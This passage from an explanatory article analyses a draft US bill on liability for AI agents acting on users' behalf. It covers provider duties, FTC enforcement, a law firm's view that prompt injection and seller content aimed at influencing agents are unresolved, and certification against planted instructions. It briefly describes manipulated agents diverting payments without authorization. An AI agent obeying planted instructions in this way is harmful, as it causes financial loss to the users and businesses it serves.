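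The draft places these duties on the agent, however, and software cannot pay damages. The provider must maintain "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, but an agent's violations count against the provider only if they form a "pattern or practice". One diverted payment would probably not make the provider liable, unless it showed that the provider's measures were inadequate. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules, and could treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The draft does not give users a right to sue, but it leaves state negligence law in place where that law is consistent with the draft.

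The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed the bill after its introduction and found that it does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The firm lists prompt injection among the unresolved issues. It also expects sellers to write content meant to influence agents, and thinks the line between persuasion and interference will be hard to draw. The bill would set up a working group of federal agencies, but the group would only propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". This arguably includes manipulated agents.

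Some of the bill's indirect effects could encourage safer agents. Under the draft, a platform could shut out an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", and losing access to a major platform might hurt a provider more than paying many capped claims. Independent bodies could also certify agents, which would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider had met its duties. This resembles a safe harbour, and its value would depend on whether the certifiers tested agents against planted instructions, which the draft does not expressly require.

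The bill might do little for the wholesaler, because it covers only agents that act on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. It could apply to the wholesaler's mailbox but not to its bank or its own supplier database. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee and will probably change there.
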